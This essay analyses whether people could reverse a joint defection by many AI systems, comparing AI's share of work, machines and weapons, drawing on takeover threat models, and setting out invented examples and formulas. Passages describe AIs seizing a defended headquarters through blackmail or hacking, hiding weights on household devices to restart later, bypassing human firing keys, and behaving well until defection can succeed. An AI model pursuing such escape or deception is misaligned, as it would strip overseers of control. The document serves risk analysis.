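# Could people reverse a joint AI defection? Share of work, machines and weapons as rival measures

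## What a joint defection is, and three ways to measure what AI controls

A joint defection is a hypothetical event in which many AI systems stop obeying people at about the same time and act towards compatible ends, either by agreement or because of a shared cause. Whether people could take back control would depend on how much they had already handed over. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether to measure this by the share of work that AI does, the machines it can operate, or the weapons and enforcement that would be on its side.

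A joint defection is a form of what policy documents call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus review of the science, reserves the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both and adds that the loss may involve one system or many and may be accidental or intended. A joint defection is an active loss involving many systems. Earlier passive loss makes it harder to reverse, since people might have to win back every job, machine and weapon they had already handed over.

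### How separate systems could defect together

AIs could most simply defect together if they were copies of one model. When a company runs the same model in many places, any flaw in it is present in all of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation can make every agent on the same model fail, and how their identical answers then look like confirmation. Copies do not always act alike, though. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) filled a simulated town with agents that all ran on the Grok model. In one of their studies, a single agent whose prompt had steered it towards crime committed 86 to 100 per cent of the crimes. A copy's behaviour therefore also depends a good deal on its instructions and situation.

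Models from different companies have much in common because their developers train them on much the same public text and tune them by similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers had since become known. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, although leaked answers in the training data may explain some of the correlation. Models from different providers also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). A buyer who counts suppliers may therefore overestimate how much their models differ.

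Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at trading. They put seven models through 64 scenarios, subtracted the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left over. The leftovers moved together, more strongly the more capable the models were, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. Some algebra shows why this matters for large populations. If *N* systems each deviate with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, then the variance of their average deviation is

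(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Adding more systems shrinks the part of the variance divided by *N* towards zero but doesn't change ρσ². Ross and colleagues estimated ρσ² at 0.010, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so adding more such models would remove at most about half of the variance.

None of these experiments measured disobedience, and models that misprice a share in the same direction are not defecting. The figures support a narrower point, that one should not assume separate systems fail independently. Many safety calculations assume this. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

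AI systems might also coordinate. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares their position to that of people in a revolt or a coup. He explains that a system that would like to seize control gains nothing by trying alone, because other systems would stop it or alert people. Once the systems could win together, trying makes sense for each of them provided the rest will join. Universal obedience and universal defection can then both be stable, and a war or another shock could tip the systems from one into the other. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems need to move before the rest follow. If this is right, years of good behaviour are weak evidence about what the same systems would do once a takeover could succeed.

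A joint defection does not require a plot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* infers from one incident that when one instance of a model becomes misaligned in the middle of a task, other instances are likely to follow, and it warns of "sudden turns" by large groups of agents. Bad ideas can also spread through agents' messages, though Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), cited by the foundation, found that risk easy to mitigate at present. One failure can also set off others, in a cascade that Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) calls a correlated automation failure. A shared input may also be enough. When Ross and colleagues gave every AI trader in a simulated market the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as they did with random traders alone.

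The phrase "compatible ends" excludes ordinary outages from the definition. Many systems failing in unrelated ways can do a lot of damage, but they don't work to stop people from repairing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency plan on this difference. Accidental loss of control tends to stop once people break the links between the systems, much as a trading halt interrupts a crash, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever people try. How likely a joint defection is remains disputed, but we can ask what people could do after one without settling that.

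### Disruption, defeat and permanent loss

Suppose the automated cranes in a country's ports stop taking orders and start moving containers on their own. If dockers unplug them and have the ports running by hand within a fortnight, the country has suffered a disruption, which people repair. If AI systems instead hold the ports, the telephone network and most power stations for a year, while a government governs what it can with what remains, the country has suffered a defeat. People can still reverse a defeat, in this case when engineers cut off the fuel and retake the stations one at a time. A loss is permanent if no plan, whatever the sacrifice, would let people reverse it.

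*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws similar distinctions. It reviews 130 works, identifies 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic cost, and sorts them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that people contain fairly easily, with damage below about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

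Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for persistence as for severity, so their chart cannot show an event that does little damage but lasts forever, or a ruinous one that people put right. The question of reversal depends on those cases. A permanent loss might do very little economic damage at first. Gruetzemacher points out that if people cannot regain control, the result need not be extinction, and humanity could live on at the margins. Permanent loss as used here is therefore broader than the strict category, and includes cases where people are alive, even comfortable, but cannot change who decides.

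A defeat can also become permanent without any event that people would notice. The point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change the outcome, could pass while shops are open and trains are running.

### What reversal would take

Reversal means that people regain lasting control after a joint defection, with damage that society survives. To do this, they have to reach the machines and either switch them off or retake them. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities, and power generation and distribution. If the system loses any one of these, it can no longer function at that scale, though it might keep operating in a region where it still has some of the others.

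People also have to stay alive while they do this. On Gruetzemacher's account, an emergency shutdown of power and production would probably affect billions of people through lost medicine, food and water. How many survived would depend on fallback, the tested ability of people to run a system without AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, so a government that destroyed every data centre in the country but could not feed its cities would not have regained control.

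Then people have to stop the AI from rebuilding. Gruetzemacher imagines a beaten system that has scattered its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When people seem to be relaxing their emergency measures, the program restarts the system with information about why its previous attempt failed. If people lift the measures too early, they have to defeat the system again. They would be in an even worse position against self-sufficient AI, which has enough machinery to maintain and multiply itself without human help.

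These jobs conflict. Blacking out the grid stops data centres quickly, but it also stops hospitals. Keeping the grid dark until engineers have searched every device makes rebuilding less likely but lengthens the time people must survive without power.

The decisive threshold is the level of delegation beyond which people would probably fail to reverse a joint defection. In his February 2023 talk, Christiano thought people would probably be all right if every system trained by deep learning turned on humanity at that time. He thought a joint takeover was quite likely to succeed in a future where AI runs the factories and data centres, does most of the monitoring and would fight the wars. If both judgements are correct, the threshold is somewhere between these two levels of delegation, and locating it requires a scale for measuring delegation.

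### Three shares

**Work share** is AI's fraction of all the work done in an economy by people and AI together, measured in hours, tasks or the money value of output. Money is the usual choice because national accounts already record it, but it can mislead badly because gross domestic product, the standard total of a country's output, adds things up at their prices. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of value a year, including 50 from human translators. AI then takes over all the translating, and the price falls so far that the same translations sell for 1. If nothing else changes, AI's share of output is 1 in 951, or about 0.1%, although it does work that used to make up 5% of the economy. The error is most serious at a bottleneck, an input that costs little but without which much other production stops. For example, software that balances the load on a power grid might cost next to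 nothing to run, so it would hardly show in a work share measured in money.

**Physical share** is the fraction of machines acting on the material world that AI can operate without human hands. The denominator includes all robots, vehicles, factory plant and grid equipment, and the numerator includes those that AI could run by itself, whether or not it currently does. A lorry that can drive itself counts towards the numerator even on days when a person drives it, but a warehouse robot that needs somebody to change its battery every evening does not. Counting every machine equally can mislead, because ten thousand robot vacuum cleaners would outweigh one harbour crane, even though only the crane can unload a ship. One can instead weight each machine by its power or by the range of jobs it can do, but the result then depends on the weights.

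**Coercive share** is the fraction of weapons, policing and enforcement that would follow AI rather than people in a conflict. It covers more than weapons, because a system that locks doors or freezes bank accounts also coerces. An inventory isn't enough to measure it, because it depends on what would happen in a conflict that has not taken place. Suppose an air force has 500 drones that AI flies and aims, but each can fire only when an officer turns a key. Counting the drones that AI guides gives a large coercive share, while counting those it can fire on its own gives zero, as long as AI has no way round the key. A software update that bypassed the key would add all 500 to AI's share without changing the number of drones.

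### Nominal and effective control

The officer's key raises a difficulty for all three counts, because nominal and effective control can differ. Nominal control is the formal right to decide, and effective control belongs to whoever's choice determines what happens. Suppose a clerk in a benefits office receives 300 claims a day, each with a machine's recommendation to pay or refuse. The clerk has the authority to overrule the machine but has not done so in two years. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists this as one way oversight fails, in which the overseer grows confident because the system has performed well and stops examining its output. If the machine began to refuse sound claims tomorrow, the clerk would refuse them too, so the clerk has nominal control of every claim and the machine has effective control.

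The clerk's formal right still matters, because a clerk who learned of a defection could stop pressing "approve", and an office that still knew how to assess claims could carry on by hand. *What failure looks like* describes a worse case, in which military leaders give an order that is ignored, and the forces they call on to deal with the disobedience ignore them too. Those leaders have only nominal control. The two situations can look identical from outside until someone gives an order that the machines would refuse. A statistician who counts the clerk's claims as human work, or the leaders' forces as under human command, is recording nominal control.

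### Two countries

Imagine two countries, Norland and Sudland, each of which runs its AI on servers inside its own borders. Norland lives by finance, software and law, and AI does most of that work. Its machines need operators, and its soldiers and police carry weapons that only they can fire. Most Sudlanders farm by hand. Sudland's mines, ports and power grid run themselves, however, and armed drones patrol its frontier and its cities. Suppose someone has measured effective control in both places and arrived at these figures:

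| | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Work share | 60% | 15% |
| Physical share | 10% | 45% |
| Coercive share | 2% | 40% |

Norland has handed over four times as much as Sudland by share of work, but Sudland has handed over far more by share of machines or weapons. If the AIs defected, Norlanders could walk into their data centres on the first afternoon and switch the systems off, but they would then have to pay wages, dispense medicines and distribute food without them. Most Sudlanders would still have food, but the engineers they sent to shut down the servers would have to get past the drones.

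The coercive share can also change while the physical share stays the same. If Sudland fitted every drone with a trigger that only a soldier could release, its coercive share might fall to 1 per cent, below Norland's, but Sudland's mines, ports and grid would be as automated as before.

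## Arguments that work decides, and arguments that force decides

Of the two imaginary countries, Norland has handed AI far more of its work, and Sudland far more of its machines and weapons. Someone who thinks that reversing a joint defection depends on who does the work will worry more about Norland, where people live off what AI produces and have little left to bargain with, while someone who thinks it depends on force will worry more about Sudland. Few writers hold either view in pure form. Those who begin with work usually bring in weapons too. Those who begin with weapons think people would have lost before any fighting started, but disagree about how long before.

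### Three hundred million copies

The best-known argument from numbers is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He leaves aside why AI systems would turn on people and asks what would happen if they all did so together. His argument doesn't require them to be smarter than people. He imagines AI systems that have no bodies but can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer.

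The number of copies comes from a division. Developing a model takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Karnofsky borrows his figures from a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. So the computing that went into training would buy

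10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same amount of computing power again to run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. He treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had. There might soon be billions.

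The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing needed to train the system and the computing needed to run each copy. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, though he says that using her central figures throughout would give more copies than his own assumptions.

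The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems with human-level skills could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.
2. If they all acted together, it would not help that many different companies and governments owned them.
3. A group with human-level skills that outnumbers people and has more resources can defeat them.
4. So a joint defection could defeat all of humanity.

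The third step needs the most support, because even three hundred million copies run on servers, and people can cut the power. In an appendix to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky grants that if a takeover became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AI systems would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting one. They might exploit security holes to use a company's servers while appearing to work for the company as usual. They might already operate enough drones to defend some territory, or strike a deal with a government. From the headquarters they would build military equipment, develop biological weapons, or break into enough computers to disable most of the other side's equipment.

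So the copies win by force rather than by numbers. They earn money, find allies and do research, which gets them a site they can defend, and then they arm. Karnofsky also defines defeat in terms of force, as AI being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody.

In a second scenario in the appendix, the danger depends even less on AI's share of work. People are cautious and let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the world's computers, so AI's work share is close to zero. Karnofsky thinks this could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single system that got loose could rent or break into other computers and find little competition for them. The danger comes from how many copies AI could run, which a low work share does not reduce.

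Several things could go wrong for the AI systems on the way from research to weapons. Making a weapon requires precision factories, raw materials, testing, and skills learned only on the job, as well as a design. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Adding researchers doesn't reliably speed up discovery either. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but neither science nor economic growth has obviously sped up to match. AI systems that rely on a human front man also need that person to stay loyal. Governments can freeze the bank accounts that pay for a headquarters and blockade the territory around it.

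How much these delays help people depends on what AI already controls. A group of systems that starts with server space and a bank balance may need years to arm itself, and people can use those years. If AI already flies the drones, it can skip that step, and Karnofsky calls defending territory fairly straightforward in such a case. AI also doesn't need a factory to break into other people's computers. So the objection is much stronger where AI's physical and coercive shares are low than where they are high.

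Putting 300 million copies to work would also be hard, even for an owner who trusted them, because somebody would have to decide what each copy does and in what order. A million drones watching a city may be easier to direct than a thousand analysts whose tasks depend on one another. At the 2021 price of about a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, the training run would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's output that year. Even if the price halved five times, the run would still cost over $300 billion.

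Costs on that scale suggest that a government would pay for much of it, and governments in a race with rivals might put drones, mines and surveillance ahead of new medicines. They might also give their AI centres separate power supplies and protection against missiles. Karnofsky's headquarters could then exist before any AI tried to find one. In that case, AI would gain control of weapons before it did much of the economy's work, and anyone tracking its share of work would get the warning late.

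### Robot armies and the last chance to act

Three years before Karnofsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued for the importance of force in the comments under Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the first of the post's two parts, AI gets better at achieving whatever people can measure, such as profit or a low rate of reported crime. These measures drift away from what people wanted, until human intentions no longer steer society. In the second part, systems that seek influence behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, and then they stop behaving well.

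Shulman complained that this left readers thinking no robot army ever seizes the world, an interpretation that had appeared in a Vox article. He thought that any army worth having by then would be robotic, that AI would either control those armies or build its own, and that people would eventually be unable to fight back even if united.

Christiano replied that he had meant control of the military as a central example of influence. But he expected failure to come before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because it should happen soon after it becomes possible and there are easier ways to win than a clean war. He worried that stressing this earlier failure would make human unity look like a solution, when it could only delay the problem. He also thought that stressing robot armies could mislead readers, because people would be in trouble with or without a literal army. Shulman accepted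 that AI might act earlier, since people are not united. But he answered that AI ends up controlling "the means of coercive force" whatever the route, and that readers should know this. Christiano agreed that he had communicated the end state badly.

Invented figures show how early the threshold could come. Suppose AI commands 30 per cent of the world's usable force and two rival blocs of states command 35 per cent each. Together the blocs have more than twice AI's force, but if each keeps half of its own at home to guard against the other, they can send only 35 per cent against AI's 30. If one bloc stays out of the fight, the other sends 17.5 per cent and probably loses.

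Shulman and Christiano therefore agree about how the story ends but disagree about which moment to watch. In the first part of Christiano's story, people lose their last chance to change the outcome before there is any robot violence. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to act in ways that look acceptable to human raters on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. He argued that by the time robots are killing everyone, it is far too late, and that the blame belongs to the earlier moment when people lost control. He guessed that the killing might come on the order of a year after that moment.

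Shulman doubted that people could stay in that in-between state. If they still had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and reverse most of the harm. If they could no longer reverse the harm, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could also imagine AI taking over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control and both kinds of country survived side by side.

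Part of the disagreement disappears if one measures effective control. By that measure, the AIs' coercive share is already high the day before the generals give an order that the machines ignore, even though nobody has yet seen a robot army. The measure is less useful in the first part of Christiano's story, where the weapons might still obey but the commanders have been watching misleading videos and see no reason to give the order.

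Counting weapons could also miss a takeover achieved mostly through persuasion. Vanessa Kosoy, who commented in the same thread, could easily imagine AI winning this way, with much of the physical fighting going on between people. The count of autonomous weapons might then be near zero when AI won. The coercive share should also include soldiers who would carry out orders that AI had in effect written, though they are much harder to count than drones.

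The researcher Richard Ngo found *What failure looks like* too vague to show which shocks people could recover from. He asked whether AI would need control over militaries or over basic infrastructure to make a failure irrecoverable, and how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from targeting them one at a time.

Ngo had objected earlier that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to police each other. The world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away at around the same time without much coordination. AI systems might also expect that if they waited, people would take influence back from them. Ngo thought coordination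 would be difficult among systems about as powerful as a company is now, and fairly easy among systems as powerful as a country.

If he is right, it matters how many separate actors hold the power, and none of the three shares measures this. The coercive share is the same whether one system runs 40 per cent of a country's weapons or four thousand unrelated systems run 40 per cent between them. But the single system can defect more easily because it doesn't have to coordinate with others.

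### Why output might give no warning

The last chance to act may come early, and Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic figures might well not reveal it. He wants to predict the point of no return, which he thinks would probably be an extended period rather than a single day. His argument doesn't depend on any one scenario. Faster growth in world output and a point of no return would both result from progress in AI, but they may require different abilities, and each would follow those abilities after some delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are about equal.

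AI could have power while doing little of the world's work, and one reason is that new AI abilities tend to be very expensive at first. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do many jobs for less than people charge. But one very capable system that cost a million dollars a day to run could still be worth the money as the power behind a political faction. That is less than four millionths of a $100 trillion world economy, so the system would add almost nothing to AI's share of work measured in money.

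Speed also matters. Before new technology affects growth figures, companies have to design and test products and robots, build factories, and displace older firms whose factories are already paid for. A political or military takeover might take less time.

Kokotajlo also thinks that AI would need much less than a takeover. It could just neutralise the people who might stop it, who were a small group of researchers and bloggers when he wrote. An AI produced by a faulty safety method would only have to support the officials who already believed the method worked. Obedient AI could do similar damage if a company or government that dismissed the risk used it to win the argument. AI built for persuasion might make the public much worse at solving problems of any kind. In another of his scenarios, superpowers in a cold war keep their best AI off the market, so it adds little to economic output.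 Destruction may also be easier than growth. He counts dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe and none who could speed up the world economy.

Kokotajlo finds a precedent in the European empires, which had conquered much of the world before world output took off. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputes this, citing estimates that world population was already growing twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the five centuries before. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies. He also says that his arguments are not conclusive, and that the point of no return could come years after growth picks up.

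One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can end human control, so we should expect some extra growth first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth would require automating an unusually large fraction of human tasks (he uses 30 per cent as an illustration), and that AI capable of this might well be able to do the tasks needed for at least one of his scenarios. His reply gives the work measure some support, because it implies that a large work share, counted in tasks, would be a late but useful sign that the danger may already have arrived.

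Output could also give an upper limit on the decisive threshold. If AI systems controlled more than half of everything the world produces, they could probably win by military force alone, without brilliant persuasion or secret weapons. The threshold would then be lower than that, and one could estimate downwards from there. However, this works only for output that AI could keep and redirect during a conflict. Norland's AI does well over half of the country's work, but it runs on servers that Norlanders could switch off within hours of a conflict starting.

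Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores a related route, in which the country that leads in AI gains complete dominance through economic growth, without aggression. This route would be harder for AI systems in a joint defection than for a country. A country has soldiers, police and courts to protect its factories while it builds more, but AI systems that had openly defected would have to protect their own. Systems that wanted human protection would have to keep appearing to obey.

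### Losing leverage without a defection

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough case for share of work as the measure. It starts from the fact that economies and states need people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies need workers and customers, so they have reason to offer what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and do better when those people are willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections or boycotts to make institutions serve human interests, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

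AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the dependence on human workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from other states. Wages shrink, people have less to spend, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on revenue such as oil money and can listen less to their citizens. None of this requires AI systems to plot together or disobey their owners.

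To track the process, they propose, among other measures, counting AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which would measure its share of work in money. They also propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount it spends without supervision. Both come closer to measuring effective control.

All this could happen to people without a joint defection, but it would leave them in a worse position if one occurred. Strikes would no longer put pressure on employers because employers would no longer need the strikers. The officials who once ran the ministries might have retired without being replaced.

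This argument also depends on who supplies the force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders or let others overthrow a government, and that even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security services. Populations have kept revolution as a last resort. Two rentier states could have the same work share, with AI doing nearly all the work and paying nearly all the tax, but one might have an army of human conscripts while the other has AI running its army and police. People in both would have lost their bargaining power as workers, but only in the first could conscripts still refuse to defend the data centres.

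In this story the AI systems still do what their owners tell them, so Shulman's earlier point applies that people with fairly trustworthy AI could use it to undo the harm. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may notice the harm and still fail to stop it. A country that held back would fall behind countries that didn't, and AI companies would spend part of their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion. This is a good reason to expect people not to agree on a reversal, but a weaker reason to think that they would fail if they did agree. A joint defection would also remove much of the competitive pressure, since AI that has stopped obeying gives no firm or country an advantage over its rivals. People would then keep such systems running mainly because they couldn't live without them.

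### An off switch that costs too much

This kind of need is central to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call irreversible entanglement. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up. People hand over larger decisions, forget how to make them, and eventually cannot separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse. They compare this to the power grid, which a country could switch off only at immense cost. They think armies would become dependent on AI too, because a modern force without it would lose to a force that had it. In this account, dependence grows without anyone seizing control, through steps that each save time or money and look sensible at the time.

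In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the idea that people can always turn AI off. They point out that it assumes people would recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines within reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. They accept that this is often true of one model on known hardware, but think it less likely where hospitals, banks or freight companies rely on the system. Such an organisation may have the legal right to stop the system and physical access to the machines, but find stopping it increasingly difficult because there is no workable alternative. They therefore ask whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, since a formal right to withdraw it does not settle this.

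They don't think this outcome is inevitable. Independent fallback, staff who have kept their skills and practice in making the change would all make interruption cheaper. They also name six factors that affect whether people can intervene:

- whether people can find the dangerous process
- whether they can observe what it does
- whether somebody has effective authority to act
- whether they can isolate the machines involved
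- how much else depends on the system
- whether independent fallback exists

They combine these six factors in a function but don't specify its form, so it yields no score. Only the last two factors concern dependence. Norland might do badly on those two and well on the other four, while Sudland might do the reverse.

How much should the cost of a shutdown deter people? Let *C* be the harm that a shutdown would do, *L* the harm from leaving AI in control after a real defection, and *p* the probability that what people are seeing is a real defection. Ignoring the chance that the shutdown fails, it is worth doing when

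*pL* > *C*.

If a shutdown would do a fifth as much harm as a lasting takeover, people should act once they are more than 20 per cent sure that a defection has happened. If practice in working without AI cut the shutdown's harm to a twentieth of the takeover's, 5 per cent would be enough. Once a defection is open, *p* is close to 1, and people should hold back only if the shutdown would be about as bad as the takeover. The argument from dependence is therefore strongest where the evidence is unclear, or where a country could not feed its people or give them medical care without AI. It is much weaker after an open defection in a country that would be poorer without AI but would survive.

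AI's share of work is a poor guide to *C*. A country that gives AI 60 per cent of its work, in advertising, games and contract law, might get through a shutdown with a bad recession. A country that gives AI only 1 per cent, all of it in water treatment and balancing the electricity grid, might be in serious trouble within days.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests an objection to their own account of entanglement. They propose deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's dangerous AI project by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They describe such sabotage as relatively easy, and recommend building AI infrastructure far from cities. If that is right, a country that depends too heavily on AI to shut it down may have a rival that could do so, since the rival doesn't have to live without the services it destroys.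 This helps less if the defection is worldwide, because the rival may no longer control its own weapons, and it would do nothing to feed the country that lost its data centres. Even so, economic dependence protects AI only from the people who depend on it, and AI would need air defences or control over outsiders' missiles to protect itself from everyone else.

If a government hesitates to switch off AI that its economy depends on, the problem can still become a military one. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects people to hold back from attacking an AI headquarters that is visibly gathering resources, because the full scale of the threat could remain ambiguous and the site might have enough weapons and human allies to make an attack dangerous. If Norland's government acts on the first afternoon, its engineers only have to switch off software in unguarded buildings, though the country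 then faces a very difficult winter. If it spends three years arguing about whether the country can manage without the software, the engineers might find armed robots guarding those buildings.

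## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

As long as AI needs people for power, repairs and chips, people might be able to defeat it by refusing to work. Armed robots could keep Norland's engineers out of a data centre, but they couldn't keep it running if its cooling pumps wore out and nobody delivered new ones. AI's physical capacity to keep itself running might therefore be the decisive measure, separate from its share of work or weapons. AI that earned half the world's income and flew every drone would still stop within weeks if its power stations needed human crews and the crews had left.

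### From quartz to power stations

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what AI would need to escape this weakness. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

The essay, first published in January 2026 in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes the chain of work involved. To keep AI from powering down, robots would have to repair and eventually replace power plants and data centers. AI could first fit more copies of itself onto the same hardware by using smaller models and more efficient code. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns), and build data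 centers and power stations to run the chips. To keep growing after that, AI would need new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran short. It would also have to cope with heat and pollution from its factories, and with rarer dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Knowing how to do all this isn't enough for an AI to keep itself running. If people still maintained the power plants by hand, it might have no robots to do that work. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and deployment would last more than a couple of years within the AI industry, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. Deployment is also the part that people can most easily control, since a government can refuse to let anyone install the robots but can't do much to stop AI from learning how a turbine works.

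Physical share is a poor guide to self-sufficiency because it is an average over all machines. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlement, makes the relevant point about factories that run unattended: a surplus of steel can't stand in for missing electronics or missing actuators, the parts that make a robot move. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, … *xₙ* be the amounts of each essential input that AI can supply by itself, measured by how many data centres each amount would support. The number of data centres AI can sustain is then

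min(*x*₁, *x*₂, … *xₙ*).

If robots can supply steel for 1,000 data centres, electricity for 800 and chips for none, AI cannot sustain any data centres without people, even if it can operate 95 per cent of the world's machines.

How soon AI would be hurt by losing an input depends heavily on the input. It might last only days or weeks without the crews at its power stations, but if it lost only the chip factories, it would still have all its existing chips. Suppose AI systems hold a million chips and a tenth of those still working fail each year. After seven years about 480,000 would be left, and AI would have had that time to work out how to make more. People trying to disable AI would therefore do much better to cut off its power than its supply of new chips.

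Some AI systems might survive even that by scavenging. Homes and offices are full of usable chips, and solar panels can work for decades without a grid. A few robots could use this equipment to build a chip factory gradually, with slow, simple methods that no company would pay for. But they would have a tiny fraction of the computing power that AI had before, and the robots' joints and batteries would wear out too. People would still have to hunt them down, but the opposition would be much smaller than a rival economy.

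### Taking people away and taking AI away

Self-sufficiency is all or nothing, so it can't show how close AI has come to it. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a test that can show this for each sector, which is to ask how far output would fall if people suddenly couldn't do any of the work. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100 per cent. Farms have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but without human labour it would all sit idle and everyone would starve, just as they would have then.

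A sector reaches adequacy once removing the people would cut output by less than 100 per cent, because machines can produce something on their own, however little. It reaches parity once removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy once output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best agree with the computer's every move.

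Here is how a copper-mining region might pass through all three, with invented outputs in thousands of tonnes a year:

| | People and AI together | People alone | AI alone | Change without AI | Change without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 30 | 0 | −70% | −100% |
| Just past adequacy | 120 | 30 | 3 | −75% | −97.5% |
| Just past parity | 200 | 30 | 40 | −85% | −80% |
| Supremacy | 400 | 30 | 420 | −92.5% | +5% |

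At first, AI plans a mine's digging and people drive the trucks. Just past adequacy, robots can dig by themselves but stop for days whenever a conveyor jams. By parity, they clear most jams themselves. At supremacy, people only hold up the work, because the robots have to slow down whenever somebody walks through the pit.

In the first row the two losses add up to 170 per cent. Write *Y* for output with both, *P* for people alone and *A* for AI alone. The loss without people is 1 − *A*/*Y* and the loss without AI is 1 − *P*/*Y*, so together they come to

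2 − (*A* + *P*) / *Y*.

This equals 1, or 100 per cent, only if people and AI would produce as much apart as together. In the first row they produce 30 apart and 100 together, because a digging plan is useless without drivers, who would waste most of their trips if they had no plan.

The loss without people is what AI would suffer if the miners walked out during a confrontation, and the loss without AI is part of what people would suffer if they shut AI down. For most of the region's history both losses are large, so each side could hurt the other badly. A work share can't show this because it divides a single total between people and AI. It also doesn't show whether people could still mine 30,000 tonnes alone. If the experienced miners retired and nobody trained replacements, that figure might fall to 5,000 tonnes while the mine's ordinary output stayed the same.

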